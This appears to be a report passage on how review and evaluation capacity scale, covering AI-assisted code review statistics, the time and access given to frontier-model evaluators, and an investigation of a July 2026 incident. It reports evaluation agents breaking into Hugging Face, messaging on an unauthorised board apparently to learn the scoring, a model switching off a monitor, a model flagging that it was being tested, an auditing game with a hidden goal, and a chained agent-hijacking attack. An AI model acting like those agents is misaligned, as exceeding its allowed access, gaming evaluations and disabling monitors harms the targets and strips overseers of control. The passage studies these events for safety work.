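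The company avoided a longer review queue mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Across all merged changes, the 90th-percentile completion time peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, although changes that people examined closely still took longer than before.

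The standard of review had changed, so the overall times before and after are not a fair comparison and do not show that reviewers had caught up. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and those who merged AI-written code did not open a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. But these measures miss problems that take longer to appear, and do not show how well anyone still understood the code.

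The study also divides the delay for individual changes into stages. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human response than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from that response to the final decision. This later stage includes waiting too, because the author has to answer comments and the reviewer has to find time to look again. AI may also have written the harder changes, which would make the comparison unfair.

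These are measurements rather than opinions, but they do not isolate the effect of hiring, because the number of reviewers, the volume of code and the use of automated review all changed together. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no spending limit on the tools.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) repeats a widely quoted finding from a 2025 report by Faros AI that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests than teams using it little, and that their review time was 91% higher. The teams may have differed in other ways, and Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it may benefit from reporting bottlenecks. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. With autonomous coding agents, recorded code changes rose by 180%, but software releases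 rose by only 30%. Review may account for some of this difference, and testing, deployment and a shortage of things worth releasing could account for the rest.

### What reviewers say about the load

Surveys and interviews show how reviewers experience the extra work, but they don't measure how long it takes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received 2,590 usable survey responses. Of those who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. About 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and overworked reviewers may have been keener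 to complain or too busy to answer.

Some of the answers concern the difficulty of reviews. Of those asked, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. Previously, a reviewer who did not understand a change could ask its author and get an answer in minutes. If the author just passes the question to an AI system, the reviewer may have to work out the answer alone. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue for such a change but does not provide the missing explanation.

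Most respondents said AI review tools made their reviews faster, but people who used the tools reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest this is because heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. In the same survey, 62% saw their exchanges with authors as less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. If the 62% are right, the company may have fewer experienced reviewers in a few years.

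Smaller studies report more striking numbers, but their evidence is weaker. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners. One, a software architect, estimated that reviewing a piece of AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. If that were typical, one developer generating code all day would need three or four full-time reviewers. But this is one person's estimate, and faster generation would raise the ratio even if review times stayed the same.

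*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes an online complaint about 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. Five pull requests of 61 lines, the median length in He and colleagues' data, would take about 45 minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. Either that team's changes were much longer, or reading the lines was a small part of the work of reviewing them.

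Baltes and colleagues also describe how more people looking for faults can lengthen the queue for those who check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of unfounded AI-generated ones. By October most reports were accurate, but they were so numerous and long that handling them still took a great deal of time. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs, and Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

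Even the direction of the trend in human review is uncertain. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, build a theory from blog posts and online discussions, so their account of causes rests on what practitioners believe. They also measured activity in public GitHub projects, where the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. This is the opposite of the trend at the company that He and colleagues studied, where people were reviewing less. Agarwal and colleagues add that the trend can reverse depending on whether the person who set an agent to work counts as an independent reviewer of its code.

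### How long AI evaluators get

The queueing example applies less to evaluators of frontier AI models, who usually have one model to test before a launch date. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

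Published accounts contain more detail about time and access than about staff. METR described its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI described the work of its other outside testers in the model's system card. In September 2025, OpenAI also described its work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a shorter engagement with Apollo Research, and Anthropic's 2025 paper on its auditing game describes what four human teams could do with different access. The table also includes the embedded evaluators that AI companies promised in September 2026.

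| Review | People and time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | About four weeks before release | The model, some full reasoning traces, information from OpenAI about the model |
| OpenAI's outside testers, GPT-5 | More than 400 people, more than 9,000 hours | The model before release |
| UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | From May 2025, with more than a dozen reports by September | Unpublished design details, versions with some safeguards off |
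| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 days from first access to release | Two early versions of the model |
| Anthropic's auditing game | Four teams, three days | Three teams had the model's weights and training data; one could only query it |
| Embedded evaluators (promised) | Based inside the company | Similar to an employee's, including the training process |

The launch date limited how much time METR and Apollo had. Within that time, access and the need to finish some steps before starting others seem to have mattered more than the number of people, though the accounts give little basis for judging what difference a larger staff would have made.

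Apollo's case is the clearest. Its researchers received one early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. They found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. They concluded that they could not learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. Ten times as many testers could have run ten times as many scenarios before the release on 5 February, but the same doubt would have applied to every result. The researchers first needed to find a test that the model did not recognise, or a way to correct for its suspicion, before repeating the scenarios.

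In the auditing game, the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its hidden goal within three days, but the fourth team, which had neither, did not find it. This one failure is weak evidence, since that team might have been less skilled or less lucky. Still, the training data contained clues that nobody could get by querying the model, so adding people to the fourth team would not have uncovered them.

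OpenAI's 400 testers worked an average of less than 23 hours each. They could split the work this way because most of them were searching for separate faults. The government institutes had to wait more for earlier steps, because they reported weaknesses, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the institutes then tested them again. The American team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's system for carrying out tasks on a computer. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but the team combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Developing it took people who knew about both software security and AI agents. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so a chain of dependent steps can be short when each step is quick.

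Embedded evaluators might save time by starting earlier. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment. In the earlier 48-day example, a model switched off a monitor. If that behaviour had appeared halfway through training, embedded evaluators could have done the first 18 days' work before the model was ready, but the 30 days of retraining and retesting would have remained. The evaluators could also ask the training staff questions without negotiating access for each one.

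### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 left investigators with far more text than one person could read. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI and Redwood Research also published reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

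If METR began after OpenAI had traced the attack, it had at most 37 days to examine three days of events. Assuming an average of 100 words per message (the files may have been much longer), one person reading 238 words a minute would need about 490 hours to read all 70,000 messages. Someone reading six hours every working day from 21 July to 26 August would have finished about a third of them, so METR would have needed more than three people doing nothing else to read everything once.

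Twenty readers dividing the messages equally could have finished in about 25 hours each, or roughly four working days, but each would have read only a twentieth of the messages. Whether that matters depends on the question. To count how many agents joined the attack, the readers could take 60 agents each, agree on what counts as joining, and add up their totals. To estimate what share of the messages discussed the scoring, one person could read a random sample of 1,000 in seven hours. The estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

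Sampling would be a poor way to find out how the attack began. If a single message first suggested it, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 70 chance of including that message. If twenty people divided up all the messages, one of them would read it but might not recognise its importance, which depends on what other agents did later. Flagging messages for others to compare would help only if this one looked unusual by itself. Language models could do much of the flagging faster, if somebody had decided what they should look for.

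The motive is even harder to establish. An agent may give one reason on the board and another in its private reasoning, and different agents may have joined for different reasons. To judge what most of them were trying to do, investigators have to compare statements with actions across many agents. Following particular conversations from beginning to end would help. A chain of 200 messages contains about 20,000 words and takes one person less than an hour and a half to read, so several investigators could read the same chain and discuss what it means. Somebody would first have to find those 200 messages among the full 70,000.
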